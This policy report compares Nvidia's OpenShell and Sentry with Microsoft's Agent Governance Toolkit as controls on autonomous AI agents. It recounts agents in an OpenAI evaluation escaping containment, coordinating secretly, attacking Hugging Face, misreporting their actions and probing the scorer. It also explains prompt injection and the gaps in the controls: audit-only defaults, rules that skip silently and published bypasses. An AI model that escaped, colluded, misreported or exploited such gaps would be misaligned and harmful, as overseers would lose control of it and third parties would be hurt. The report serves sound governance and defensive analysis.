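# Who Sets the Limits on Autonomous AI Agents: Vendors' Control Tools and Government Rules

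## What agent controls are and how one becomes a standard

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks in several steps and act on real systems. An agent can send an email, for example, where a chatbot would only draft it. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), Interface's policy brief on liability for agents, emphasizes that an agent plans and carries out a sequence of actions without constant human supervision. An agent control is any mechanism that limits, records or stops what an agent does. During 2026 several large technology companies released such controls, often for free, and in designing them decided questions that most legislatures had not yet addressed. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but most of those obligations apply only from December 2027 (Glassman, *Agentic AI Governance Doesn’t Have to Be Complicated*,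 2026).

An agent that pays a company's invoices might read the bills that suppliers email, look up the matching purchase orders and instruct the bank to pay. It could pay a bill twice, pay a fraudster whose email contains text written to redirect it (a prompt injection), or do more than anyone asked. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) recounts an early example of an agent doing more than it was asked. A user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for $31, although OpenAI had given assurances that Operator would ask for confirmation first.

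### Where a control can sit

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributes an agent's behaviour to four layers: the model, the harness (the software that gives a model its memory, context and tools), the tools and the environment the agent runs in. This report needs to distinguish only three places to explain who sets the limits.

The first is the model's training. The company that trains the model can teach it to distrust a supplier whose bank details have suddenly changed. This is alignment, which concerns what an agent tries to do, and it may help in situations nobody foresaw. But training only makes the behavior more likely, and the company paying the invoices usually can't change what the model has learned.

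The next layer is the application around the model. Whoever builds the invoicing product writes the model's instructions, chooses its tools and decides whether a person must approve a payment. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes a sharp distinction within this layer, using the terms of its formal model.

It treats a policy as a function that takes in, among other things, which agent is acting, its past steps and the step it now proposes. A written instruction such as "never send emails" is not a policy in this sense, because it makes the action less likely but doesn't block it if the agent proposes it anyway. Access control, such as withholding the payment tool, does enforce a limit, but it ignores the agent's past steps. A rule such as "make no payment to an account number that arrived by email this morning" depends on those steps, so only a check made while the agent runs can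 enforce it.

That check can happen in the third place, the runtime and the hardware beneath it. A runtime is the software layer that runs an agent and handles its actions. Nvidia offers one called OpenShell. It puts each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can reach only what the policy allows. A supervisor program outside the agent's own process checks each outgoing request and inserts the real passwords only after the request passes. Nvidia combines OpenShell with further enforcement in its BlueField-4 chips.

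All this is containment, which means limiting what an agent can reach, whatever it is trying to do. The argument for it is that a model can get around any control embedded in its own context, as the research firm IDC warns in ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. Containment can also fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

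*AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) argues that a runtime should work with any model and leave task-specific logic to the application. Because of this generality, one vendor's runtime can serve many companies, but it handles files and network requests rather than business objects such as invoices.

### Policy and mechanism

The policy is the written set of rules for what an agent may and may not do. Glassman recommends a written mandate before any agent goes live, covering what it may decide alone, what it may spend and when it must hand over to a person. The invoice agent's policy lets it pay up to $5,000 against a matching purchase order and requires it to ask the finance manager about anything above that. The mechanism is whatever enforces this limit by holding back a $6,000 payment.

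*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes an architecture with this division. A central control plane, which agents cannot modify, defines and distributes the policies, and small programs called sidecars run next to each agent and enforce them. On paper, then, the deployer (the organisation that runs the agent for its own purposes) sets the policies, and the vendor only supplies the tools for applying them.

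In practice, some rules cannot be translated into software controls. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives four conditions for a good runtime control: the event is observable before it happens, the rule is determinate enough to apply, the interruption is tolerable, and a later review would come too late. The $5,000 limit plausibly meets all four, but "treat small suppliers fairly" fails at least the first two. Published standards often leave the translation undone. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, one of whose controls is to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", but somebody still has to define "unauthorized" in terms that software can check.

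Default settings can determine whether a rule stops an agent or only records what it did. By default, OpenShell blocks every connection to a destination that the deployer has not listed. But suppose the deployer lists a bank and adds a rule that the agent may read balances but not make payments. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, as it stood in mid-2026, the default for such request-level rules is "audit", which means that OpenShell logs the violation but still forwards the payment request. Nvidia chose this default because blocking from the first day can break the agent's work, and it advises deployers to switch to "enforce" once they have validated their rules. Until they do, the agent can still make payments. Microsoft's *apm-policy.yml schema* takes a similar approach, with an enforcement setting that can be off,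 warn or block, and is warn by default.

A default can also favour one product over another. The May 2026 version of Nvidia's *Default Policy Reference* rates the built-in policy's coverage as full for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, partial for OpenCode and none for OpenAI's Codex. Codex users must supply their own complete policy before the agent can reach its model. An agent that works immediately has an advantage, though the difference in coverage need not reflect favouritism.

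The options a tool offers also limit which rules a company can set. In Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference*, also from May 2026, a rule for an ordinary web interface can specify the host, request type, path and query parameters, but it has no field for the amount in a payment request. So the $5,000 limit, probably the first rule a finance department would want, has to be enforced in the application or at the bank.

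Logging follows the same pattern. Nvidia advertises an audit trail of every decision to allow or deny. But OpenShell checks only the host, the port and the program making the connection, unless the deployer turns on request inspection for that destination. Without request inspection, the trail can show that the agent contacted the bank but not what it asked the bank to do.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe an earlier case in which a mechanism settled a policy question. In 2019 Google announced a new programming interface for extensions to its Chrome browser. Extensions had been able to inspect and cancel requests as they happened. The new interface required them to declare their filtering rules in advance, up to a maximum number, though Google did not ban any ad blocker. Google cited security and performance, and developers still dispute how much blocking power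 was lost. The comparison with agent controls is limited because Google sells the advertising that blockers remove, while Nvidia has no equally obvious stake in whether a forbidden payment request is blocked or only logged. In both cases, though, what looks like an engineering choice among workable designs determines what users can do.

### Kinds of standard, and the routes to a binding one

A de facto standard is a design that most of a market follows although no authority requires it. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, is close to being one. Anthropic released it in late 2024, and Gamba and colleagues report that major providers adopted it within twelve months. A formal standard is a voluntary specification that a recognised standards body has adopted under published procedures, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI systems. A legally binding standard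 is one that a law or regulator obliges people to meet. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, formal standards can define how an agent proves its identity and what evidence it must leave, but only governments can decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalties are.

A design can travel from the first kind to the last by several routes:

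- Bundling: a vendor ships the control with something customers already want, as Nvidia did when it offered OpenShell together with models and ready-made agent blueprints, a package that Waters (2026), in *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents*, describes.
- Procurement: large buyers make the control a condition of purchase, which Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) urges the biggest deployers to do jointly, as far as antitrust law allows.
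- Insurance: insurers refuse cover without it, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).
- Courts: judges deciding whether a company took reasonable care look to industry standards, according to Interface, so common practice can become the measure of negligence.
- Citation in law: a government requires compliance with a text that a private body wrote, as more than 140 jurisdictions do with international accounting standards, by the count of Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

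In the accounting case, regulators demanded changes before they gave the standard any force. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, recounts that the accounting profession's own bodies set up the international committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for 25 years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the board separated from the industry that paid for it, and its members left their firms to serve full-time. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto, but only over who sits on the board.

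A company can also establish a standard without such a bargain by bundling it into a product people already use. Google co-founded the Coalition for Better Ads, which published standards for unacceptable advertising in 2017, and from 2019 Chrome filtered ads by those standards for every user. According to Gamba and colleagues, the coalition had no formal consumer representation and no independent review. By the time anyone asks for either, leaving a dominant design may be harder than staying with it (lock-in), and one flaw may affect all its users at once (correlated failure).

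### Accountability and five questions

Accountability is a duty to explain one's decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. Observer gives Barings as an example of its absence. The British bank collapsed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson hid losses of about £827 million. Leeson also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades. An internal audit had flagged this weakness the year before, but management was slow to act. Observer concludes that no agent should be able to alter the only authoritative record of its actions.

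With agents there is the further difficulty that Interface calls the "many hands" problem. One company trains the model behind the invoice agent, another builds the application, a third supplies the runtime and a fourth runs the whole thing. Each can point at the others. Five questions help to pin down where responsibility lies:

1. Who writes the rule? The finance department may write the spending limit while the vendor writes the default that decides whether a breach of it stops the payment.
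2. Who can change it? Some of OpenShell's protections have no setting for deployers to adjust. Its code is open, so a company with the skill could alter them, but most will take what Nvidia ships.
3. Who checks that it works? This could be the vendor, the deployer, an outside auditor or a public inspector, and the answer is worth little if the checker depends on the party under inspection.
4. Who pays when it fails? A bank whose agent moves money without authority answers to its clients and regulators, in Observer's example. Most agent developers, Joshi notes, disclaim responsibility by supplying their products "as-is".
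5. Who can refuse it? A deployer can decline a runtime while alternatives exist. The supplier whose invoice goes unpaid never had a choice.

### The positions in brief

Supporters of leaving the limits to vendors argue that the people who build agents are the first to see how they fail and can change a control in weeks. Governments tend to act late, as even critics of the industry accept. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) recalls that doctors had identified black lung in the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of the coal dust that causes it began in 1969. Vendors also have a commercial reason to be trustworthy, since companies will not hand their payments to an agent they cannot control. Private rules can also restrict what a vendor does. Gadinis reports that Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since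 2019 and once rejected putting real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. City Journal considers self-regulation the path with "the best prospect for sensible measures", and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as a step towards self-regulation.

Supporters of government rules argue that governments have authority over all vendors, whereas a careful vendor cannot bind a careless one, which may gain customers by being cheaper or less of a nuisance. Brookings warned in 2024 of a "race to the bottom" without uniform, enforceable safety standards, with the rest of society bearing the costs. How much risk to accept, and on whose behalf, is also a question of values, which a company answers with its shareholders in mind. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress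 must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, therefore want federal rules, with representation for civil society and for the people AI affects. Supporters of this view are wary when the industry asks for regulation. The Los Angeles Times column argues that AI companies favour regulation so long as they have designed it.

Some proposals have governments set the goals and private bodies work out the details. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones (a technical deficit), while industry standards leave public choices in private hands (a democratic deficit). Under their scheme, a government sets the priorities and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must buy oversight from one of them. A proposal published in Lawfare is closer to the American financial system, where FINRA, an industry body,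 polices brokerage firms under federal supervision. Gadinis objects to tying such a body to a federal official, because a Supreme Court decision of June 2026 lets the president dismiss almost any federal official at will. He prefers an independent board on the accounting model, with auditors to verify compliance. Under all three schemes, the regulated companies pay for their own oversight, directly or indirectly, and a private regulator that competes for their business has a reason to be lenient unless the government is willing to revoke its licence.

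## Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, also began offering controls for AI agents in 2026. Its Open Agent Safety Platform combines the free OpenShell runtime with Sentry, a monitor that runs on a separate Nvidia chip. Nvidia presents the platform as an engineering response to a series of incidents in which agents broke out of tests. It introduced the platform while others were calling for slower development or new laws.

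### From OpenShell to the reference architecture

Nvidia launched its OpenShell software on 16 March 2026, according to the company's index of posts about it. In the launch post, Nvidia told customers that infrastructure decisions made in the next six to twelve months would shape how companies deploy agents "for a long time". This is a sales pitch, but it also fairly describes lock-in. In June, Nvidia announced that the manufacturer Foxconn was building a factory agent with OpenShell's controls.

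From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

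Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* says that Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 actions afterwards. That figure also circulates and is easy to mistake for a count of agents, but it doesn't conflict with the figure of 700 agents. If those agents had carried out all 17,000 actions, they would have averaged about 24 each.

Nvidia published that text on 27 July to found the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of about 120 companies and organisations that share open security tools. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance to improve AI safety* (2026) describes the alliance as a response to recent breaches. Nvidia says closed AI tools blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the intrusion because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines.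 The alliance's founders conclude that defenders need open models and ask policymakers not to impose blanket restrictions on such models.

Nvidia launched the platform on 28 September by combining OpenShell, now at version 0.1.0, with Sentry. In October, at its GTC Berlin conference, the company added the OpenShell Reference Architecture. This is a reference design (a published blueprint from which other companies build products) that assigns each job to a particular piece of Nvidia hardware.

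On 27 October Nvidia released OpenShell 0.1.6. Its gateway, the component that manages the policies, will not start unless the deployer has configured authentication. Earlier versions of the gateway could apparently run without it. Version 0.1.7, released on 3 November, changed the log format, which breaks set-ups built for the old one.

### How OpenShell checks a request

In an October post, Nvidia (2026) lists four components: the gateway, the sandbox, the supervisor that checks outgoing requests, and a policy prover that checks the policies.

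The deployer writes the policy as a text file with two kinds of rules. Some of them fix which folders the agent can read or change, and the deployer cannot alter these without destroying the sandbox and creating a new one. The network rules can change while the agent runs. Nvidia's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, which predates the September release, describes what happens when the agent tries to contact another system:

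1. The connection goes to a proxy, because the sandbox gives the agent no other way out. (Calls to the AI model take a separate managed route.)
2. The proxy looks up the destination and the program making the call. Both must match the same entry in the policy. An approved program cannot call an unlisted address, and an unlisted program cannot call an approved one.
3. If the deployer has turned on request inspection for that destination, the proxy decrypts the connection. It then compares each web request's method (roughly, whether it reads or writes) and its path with the rules.
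4. A request that passes goes out with the real credentials. OpenShell denies any connection to an unlisted destination.

A person can sometimes overrule that denial. In NemoClaw, Nvidia's package for running agents inside OpenShell, a request to an unlisted address prompts the operator to approve or deny it on the spot, according to Nvidia's *Network Policies*. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its messaging product Slack so that staff can approve or deny requests for extra permissions there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*.

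The policy prover checks changes of this kind. An organisation sets an upper limit on what any agent may ever do, and the prover checks whether a policy stays within it. Nvidia calls this formal verification, which means a mathematical check of everything the rules would permit, whereas an ordinary test would try only some cases. The prover can establish that no rule gives the agent write access to the payroll system. The organisation still has to judge whether the limit itself is sensible.

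The documentation describes two minor limitations in these protections. A tightened network rule applies only from the next connection, so it does not cut off a raw data stream that is already open. File protection relies on Landlock, a Linux security feature. On a machine without Landlock, OpenShell by default logs a warning and runs the agent without that protection. To stop the agent from running unprotected, a deployer must choose a stricter setting, which Nvidia recommends only where any gap is unacceptable.

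### The invoice agent under an OpenShell policy

Suppose a company wants its invoice agent to read purchase orders, look up balances and make payments. In OpenShell's format, the network part of the policy could look like this (the addresses are invented):

```yaml
network_policies:
  purchase_orders:
    endpoints:
      - host: orders.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
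        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/invoice-agent
  bank:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.bank.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: /accounts/*/balance
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /payments
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/invoice-agent
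```

The agent then makes three requests:

- **Allowed:** it sends a payment instruction to the bank. The address and the program match the bank entry, and the entry permits a POST (a request that submits something) to the payments path.
- **Refused:** an invoice is $400 higher than its purchase order, and the agent tries to edit the order so that the two agree. The address and the program match, but read-only access covers only requests that fetch information.
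- **Refused:** hidden text in a supplier's email tells the agent to upload the company's supplier list to an outside website. The policy has no entry for that website, so the connection fails before any data leaves.

The line `enforcement: enforce` blocked the edit to the order. Under the default "audit" setting, the edit would have gone through, but the upload would still have failed.

Suppose a fraudster has taken over a real supplier's email account. He sends an invoice for $4,800 that matches an open purchase order and says the supplier has changed banks. The agent pays, and the company loses its money. Every control worked as designed, but none stopped the payment because the request went to the right bank from the right program by a permitted method, and the amount was below the $5,000 approval limit.

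The company could close this hole by having the bank hold any payment to a new account, but somebody has to think of the fraud first. Other bad payments have no such warning sign. The goods may never have arrived, or an employee may have invented the order for a friend's firm. Whether such a payment is legitimate depends on facts outside the request, which a list of addresses and methods can't check. As Gulf News points out in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, the platform enforces boundaries that somebody set beforehand and cannot prevent every harmful action. The remaining cases need judgement from a person or the model, so the model's alignment matters even inside a perfect sandbox.

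### How Sentry watches from another chip

OpenShell runs on the same processor as the agent, so an agent that broke out of its sandbox and took over the machine could, in principle, switch OpenShell off. Nvidia addresses this risk with Sentry, which runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, in effect a small separate computer that handles a server's network traffic.

In the reference design, the agent runs on an Nvidia Vera processor, and its only connection to the model passes through BlueField-4. An agent repeatedly sends the model an account of what has happened and gets back the next step, so BlueField-4 can follow the agent's work and stop it by closing that connection.

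*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (Nvidia, 2026) describes two main tools. DOCA Tower is a proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic and checks it against rules, much as OpenShell's own proxy does. DOCA Argus reads the memory of the agent's environment from outside, so Sentry doesn't have to rely on what the agent or the host machine reports. Together, the tools allow rules that depend on the state of the software as well as on the request. For example, Sentry can refuse a request if the program behind it no longer matches the version the company approved. It can also use AI models to look for signs that an agent has drifted from its task.

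When Sentry finds a violation, it can cut the agent off. It also keeps tamper-evident records on BlueField-4, where the agent can't reach them. This meets the requirement that Observer draws from the Barings collapse.

Sentry would probably not have saved the $4,800. Paying invoices is the agent's task, so a model trained to spot drift would have had little to detect unless it flagged the new bank details. The drift detector is also an AI model and can be wrong. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("Nvidia monitors Nvidia") leaves open whether Sentry can reliably catch all unwanted behaviour, since that depends on how well the deployer configures the rules and whether the monitor recognises a problem.

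### What the evidence supports

No outside laboratory appears to have published a test of OpenShell or Sentry by early November 2026. The best evidence is Nvidia's own experiment, reported in Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. In ten 30-minute sessions and two of two hours, "challenger" agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and got one wrong, approving a malformed proposal that contained write authority. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

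These results support putting a fixed check behind an AI reviewer, since the reviewer failed once and the check caught it. They are weak evidence for the platform as a whole, because the agents sought only one permission on one repository, and the results don't show what would happen if an agent attacked the sandbox itself. Twelve sessions is also a small sample. If agents could break through in one session out of five, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no breakthroughs in twelve sessions.

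Nvidia's best-known figure, that Sentry can quarantine an agent "within milliseconds", is less well supported. The news reports all attribute it to Nvidia, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that the company gave few details. The figure is plausible, because a chip that handles network traffic can drop a connection very quickly. But it only covers the time after Sentry detects a violation. How long detection takes and how often Sentry misses a violation matter more, because an agent can make a bad payment with a single request.

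Nvidia also claims that Sentry can raise agent capacity by up to 20%, but Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* reports the figure without a baseline. The gain presumably comes from moving security work off the main processor. It concerns how many agents a server can run, not how safe they are. The one set of outside measurements that Nvidia cites also concerns performance rather than safety. In it, the cloud company CoreWeave found that sandboxes started more than three times faster on Vera than on a leading rival processor.

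The claimed total of more than 100 partners is a measure of interest, because the partners' involvement ranges from using the platform to exploring it. According to Biometric Update, SpaceXAI is using the platform, SAP is embedding OpenShell in its products, and Scale AI is "working toward" an integration. In Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, however, Scale AI's chief executive said the company was already using the reference design. The banks BBVA and Santander are only exploring the architecture.

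HotHardware notes that AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and OpenAI are missing and attributes this to competition over AI chips. That explanation is plausible for AMD and Intel, although Intel had joined the alliance in July. OpenAI's absence is the most awkward, because its agents carried out the breach that did the most to create demand for the product.

Nvidia (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, comes close to claiming that the platform would have stopped that breach had OpenAI been using it. Of all the claims made for the platform, this one has the least support. Nvidia's engineers write that the security controls in place during the recent breakouts "were insufficient", which implies that better ones would have worked. Parts of this are believable. OpenShell refuses connections to unlisted addresses, and a monitor on separate hardware might have noticed hundreds of agents coordinating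 well before 20 July. But nobody appears to have rerun the attack against OpenShell, let alone Sentry. The outcome would also have depended on the policy that OpenAI wrote, and an evaluation of hacking skill has to give agents more freedom than an invoice agent needs.

### Nvidia's position as seller

Help Net Security quotes Huang as saying that, in the reference architecture, agents can "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField". All three are Nvidia products. When Nvidia calls Sentry independent, it means independent of the agent and of the machine the agent runs on. That separation is useful, but Sentry still depends on Nvidia, the company that sells the agent's hardware.

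Nvidia has a conflict of interest in several respects. Huang expects businesses to deploy billions of agents, and Nvidia earns money from the chips they run on, so it gains if customers and legislators believe the safety problem is under control. Because it also sells controls, it gains if people accept "insufficient controls" as the explanation for the incidents. It also has a reason to prefer lenient defaults, because a monitor that often halted legitimate work would make agents less attractive. These incentives don't show that Nvidia has designed anything badly, and the previous section explained a reasonable engineering case for the audit default. But a deployer cannot tell from the outside whether the engineering case or Nvidia's commercial interest carried more weight.

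In Nvidia's favor, it supplies chips to rival AI developers, so it has less motive than any one of them to hide how that developer's agents behave. Hardwareluxx notes that the deployer's policy determines what an agent may do. Anyone can read OpenShell's code. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, is a major contributor to it, according to Channel Post MEA's *Red Hat and NVIDIA Support a New Class of Autonomous Agents*.

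OpenShell has a permissive Apache licence and runs on ordinary Intel-type (x86) and Arm processors, and the wider architecture works on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. But Sentry is available only on Nvidia's own servers for now, HotHardware reports. Anyone who runs agents on other machines can therefore use OpenShell's sandbox but not Sentry, the separate watchdog, which they need most when the sandbox fails.

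Nvidia's strategy also includes rival companies' agents. According to Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, the strongest competitive signal is that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor run unmodified inside OpenShell. Nvidia doesn't need to win the market for agents if everyone else's agents run inside its software. Futurum also warns that companies that treat NemoClaw as sufficient governance "will be underprotected".

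Nvidia supplies OpenShell under the Apache licence "as is", without warranty. If the controls fail, the deployer bears the $4,800 loss unless it has negotiated better terms.

### The argument that engineering is enough

"Safety and security require full-stack engineering," Huang said at the September launch, meaning work on every layer from the chip to the application. Put together with what his engineers have written, the case against broad regulation runs as follows:

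1. Agents cannot police themselves.
2. The recent incidents were failures of containment.
3. Engineering outside the agent can prevent such failures.
4. The companies that sell agents and controls have good commercial reasons to do that engineering.
5. Broad regulation is therefore unnecessary.

Nvidia's launch material supports every part of the argument except its conclusion. Huang's statements in the two Help Net Security reports don't mention regulation, and the September one welcomes cooperation with public-sector organisations. Nvidia also signed the voluntary White House accord on AI safety the day after the launch. The alliance's objection is narrower and concerns blanket restrictions on open models. Nvidia's engineers do respond to the debate about slowing down by calling for faster safety research instead. Still, the conclusion is the part that matters to lawmakers, regardless of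 who draws it.

It is hard to dispute that agents cannot police themselves. Nvidia's engineers point out that some of the escaped agents misreported what they had done, and a control that relies on the agent's own report is useless when that happens.

The diagnosis of the incidents is only partly right. OpenAI's containment failed, but so did the agents' alignment. METR found that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, which no one had asked them to do. Nvidia's own engineers blame a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions, and a sandbox doesn't make instructions clearer.

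Engineering outside the agent can probably solve much of the problem of what an agent can reach. Nvidia compares the platform to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating each page instead of trusting its author, and to the lock icon that marks an encrypted connection, though the web certificates behind that icon have had problems. OpenAI's test environment was also engineering outside the agent, and its breach shows both that agents need external limits and that these limits can fail even when a competent company builds them. This kind of engineering cannot address payments like the $4,800 one.

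Sellers have reason to invest in safety, but their customers care most about their own losses. Hugging Face bore the damage from OpenAI's evaluation even though it was not a customer in that evaluation.

Even if all four premises were fully true, the conclusion would not follow, because nobody has to use a tool just because it exists. OpenShell had been free to download for four months when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Sentry is optional and requires particular hardware. A deployer could install OpenShell and leave its request rules on "audit" indefinitely, and nobody outside the company would know. The premises arguably support regulation. If every powerful agent needs limits that it cannot override, and a free runtime can supply many of them, then a legal duty to have such limits would constrain careless companies without adding much burden for careful ones.

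Defenders of the market reply that companies that skip the controls will have accidents, lose customers and pay more for insurance, and that large buyers will start to require containment in their contracts. The market also moves fast. OpenShell went from version 0.1.0 to 0.1.7 in about five weeks. A statute that had prescribed the September design would already be out of date.

This works reasonably well where the buyer suffers the loss and can judge the product. The company with the invoice agent, for example, will tighten its policy after losing $4,800. The approach works badly for outsiders like Hugging Face, because the deployer doesn't bear their losses unless a court makes it pay. Buyers also have little evidence for judging the product as long as the vendor runs the tests. An independent trial of OpenShell and Sentry would strengthen the market argument more than signing another hundred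 partners.

The point about speed is a good objection to writing a particular design into law. It is a weaker objection to a law that states the result, for example that an agent must not be able to switch off its own limits, and leaves the method open. The wording would also affect competition. Companies could meet a duty to keep an agent's limits outside its reach with OpenShell or a rival's sandbox, but a duty to monitor agents from separate hardware would for now favour Nvidia, which already sells such hardware.

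## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit, free software for controlling AI agents, on 2 April 2026. The toolkit's creator, Imran Siddique, wrote in Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* that agent governance is "too important to be controlled by any single vendor". The company published the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it, and said it hoped to move the project to a foundation. So far, this openness has only partly solved the problem of one company setting the rules. A company can change the rules in its own copy, but Microsoft still decides what goes into the version that everyone else installs.

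### What the toolkit checks

Unlike OpenShell, Microsoft's toolkit works inside the application. It hooks into frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain, and its policy engine intercepts each action before the agent carries it out. Microsoft says 99% of these checks add less than a tenth of a millisecond of delay.

Because the toolkit deals with actions rather than network traffic, it can apply the $5,000 payment limit that OpenShell's policy format has no field for. In the format of Microsoft's *Tutorial 02 — Trust and Identity*, the rule could look like this:

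```yaml
rules:
  - name: large-payments
    condition:
      field: action.amount
      operator: gt
      value: 5000
    action: require_approval
    priority: 10
```

The application has to supply the amount under exactly that name. If a developer calls the field `total` instead, the condition counts as false and the toolkit skips the rule. Microsoft's *Tutorial 17 — Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* calls this "a safe default". It is safe when the rule grants a permission, but when the rule withholds one, a $6,000 payment goes through without approval unless something else stops it.

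Microsoft matched the toolkit to a list of ten risks that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, issued in December 2025:

| Risk | What can happen | Microsoft's control |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Planted text redirects the agent | A classifier that judges the intent of an action |
| Tool misuse | The agent does harm with a tool it is allowed to use | Limits on each tool |
| Identity abuse | An agent acts with someone else's rights | Cryptographic identities and trust scores |
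| Supply chain | A plugin contains malicious code | Signed plugins |
| Code execution | The agent runs harmful code | Privilege rings with resource limits |
| Memory poisoning | False information enters the agent's memory | A majority vote among several models |
| Insecure communications | An outsider reads or alters messages between agents | Encryption |
| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | Circuit breakers that cut off a failing part |
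| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent seemed reliable | Approval by a quorum, meaning several people |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its task | Isolation, falling trust scores and a kill switch |

Microsoft claims that this is the first toolkit to address all ten risks, but this means only that each risk has a component assigned to it. According to Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment for companies considering the software, the project lists among its own limitations that it does not detect prompt injections hidden in material the agent reads. Such injections are a common way to hijack an agent's goal, the first risk in the table. The toolkit also fails to connect actions that are harmless one at a time, such as reading a database and then posting a message to Slack.

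There is little outside evidence on the toolkit. Gooding (2026), in *Microsoft Releases Open Source Toolkit for AI Agent Runtime Security*, noted five days after the release that Microsoft had published no independent validation of the intent classifier and that no third-party audit existed. Rubinlake cites an independent team that read the code, considered the architecture sound on paper and published 15 ways to bypass the enforcement. It advises companies to assume that these bypasses still work until they have checked their own version.

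### How an agent loses a permission

The toolkit gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1000. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* divides the score into four parts: compliance with the rules (35%), success at tasks (25%), absence of unusual behaviour (25%) and valid identity (15%). The total places the agent in one of five tiers: untrusted below 300, probationary from 300, standard from 500, trusted from 700 and "verified partner" from 900. The score also determines the agent's privilege ring, an idea borrowed from processors, which reserve the most dangerous operations for the most trusted programs. Agents scoring 900 or above are in ring 0 and have full access, while those scoring below 500 are in ring 3 and need approval to act.

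Suppose a company registers its invoice agent with a verified human sponsor, the person who answers for it. The agent starts at 600. It then breaks one rule by trying to edit a purchase order. The fixed penalty is 50 points off the compliance part, and because that part counts for 35%, the total falls by 17.5 points to about 582. What the agent loses depends on which of Microsoft's three suggested sets of thresholds the company has adopted:

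| | Conservative | Moderate | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to read data | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Score needed to write data | 600 | 500 | 300 |
| Score needed to send email | 700 | 600 | 400 |
| Effect of the violation | Loses write access | Loses email | None |

The agent remains in the standard tier throughout. At the guide's recovery rate of ten points a day, it gets its permission back after two days of good behaviour, even if no one has investigated what went wrong.

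By the same arithmetic, a failed task lowers the agent's score by 25 points, more than breaking a rule does, because it takes 100 points off a part that counts for 25%. Production tasks count triple. This ranking is odd for a safety tool, though it makes sense for a company that mainly wants tasks completed. The guide gives no reason for it.

The $4,800 payment to the fraudster would tend to raise the agent's score until somebody reported it, because a completed task in Microsoft's Tutorial 17 sends positive signals for both compliance and quality.

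### Who chose the numbers

Microsoft's toolkit team chose the starting score, the weights and the tier boundaries, and deployers can change most of them. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, marks the starting score and the weights as defaults. It marks the tier boundaries as binding on every implementation but also lists the same boundary values among the defaults. The calibration guide briefly explains each starting score (an agent with a sponsor "must prove itself", for example) but gives no data on how agents with that score behaved.

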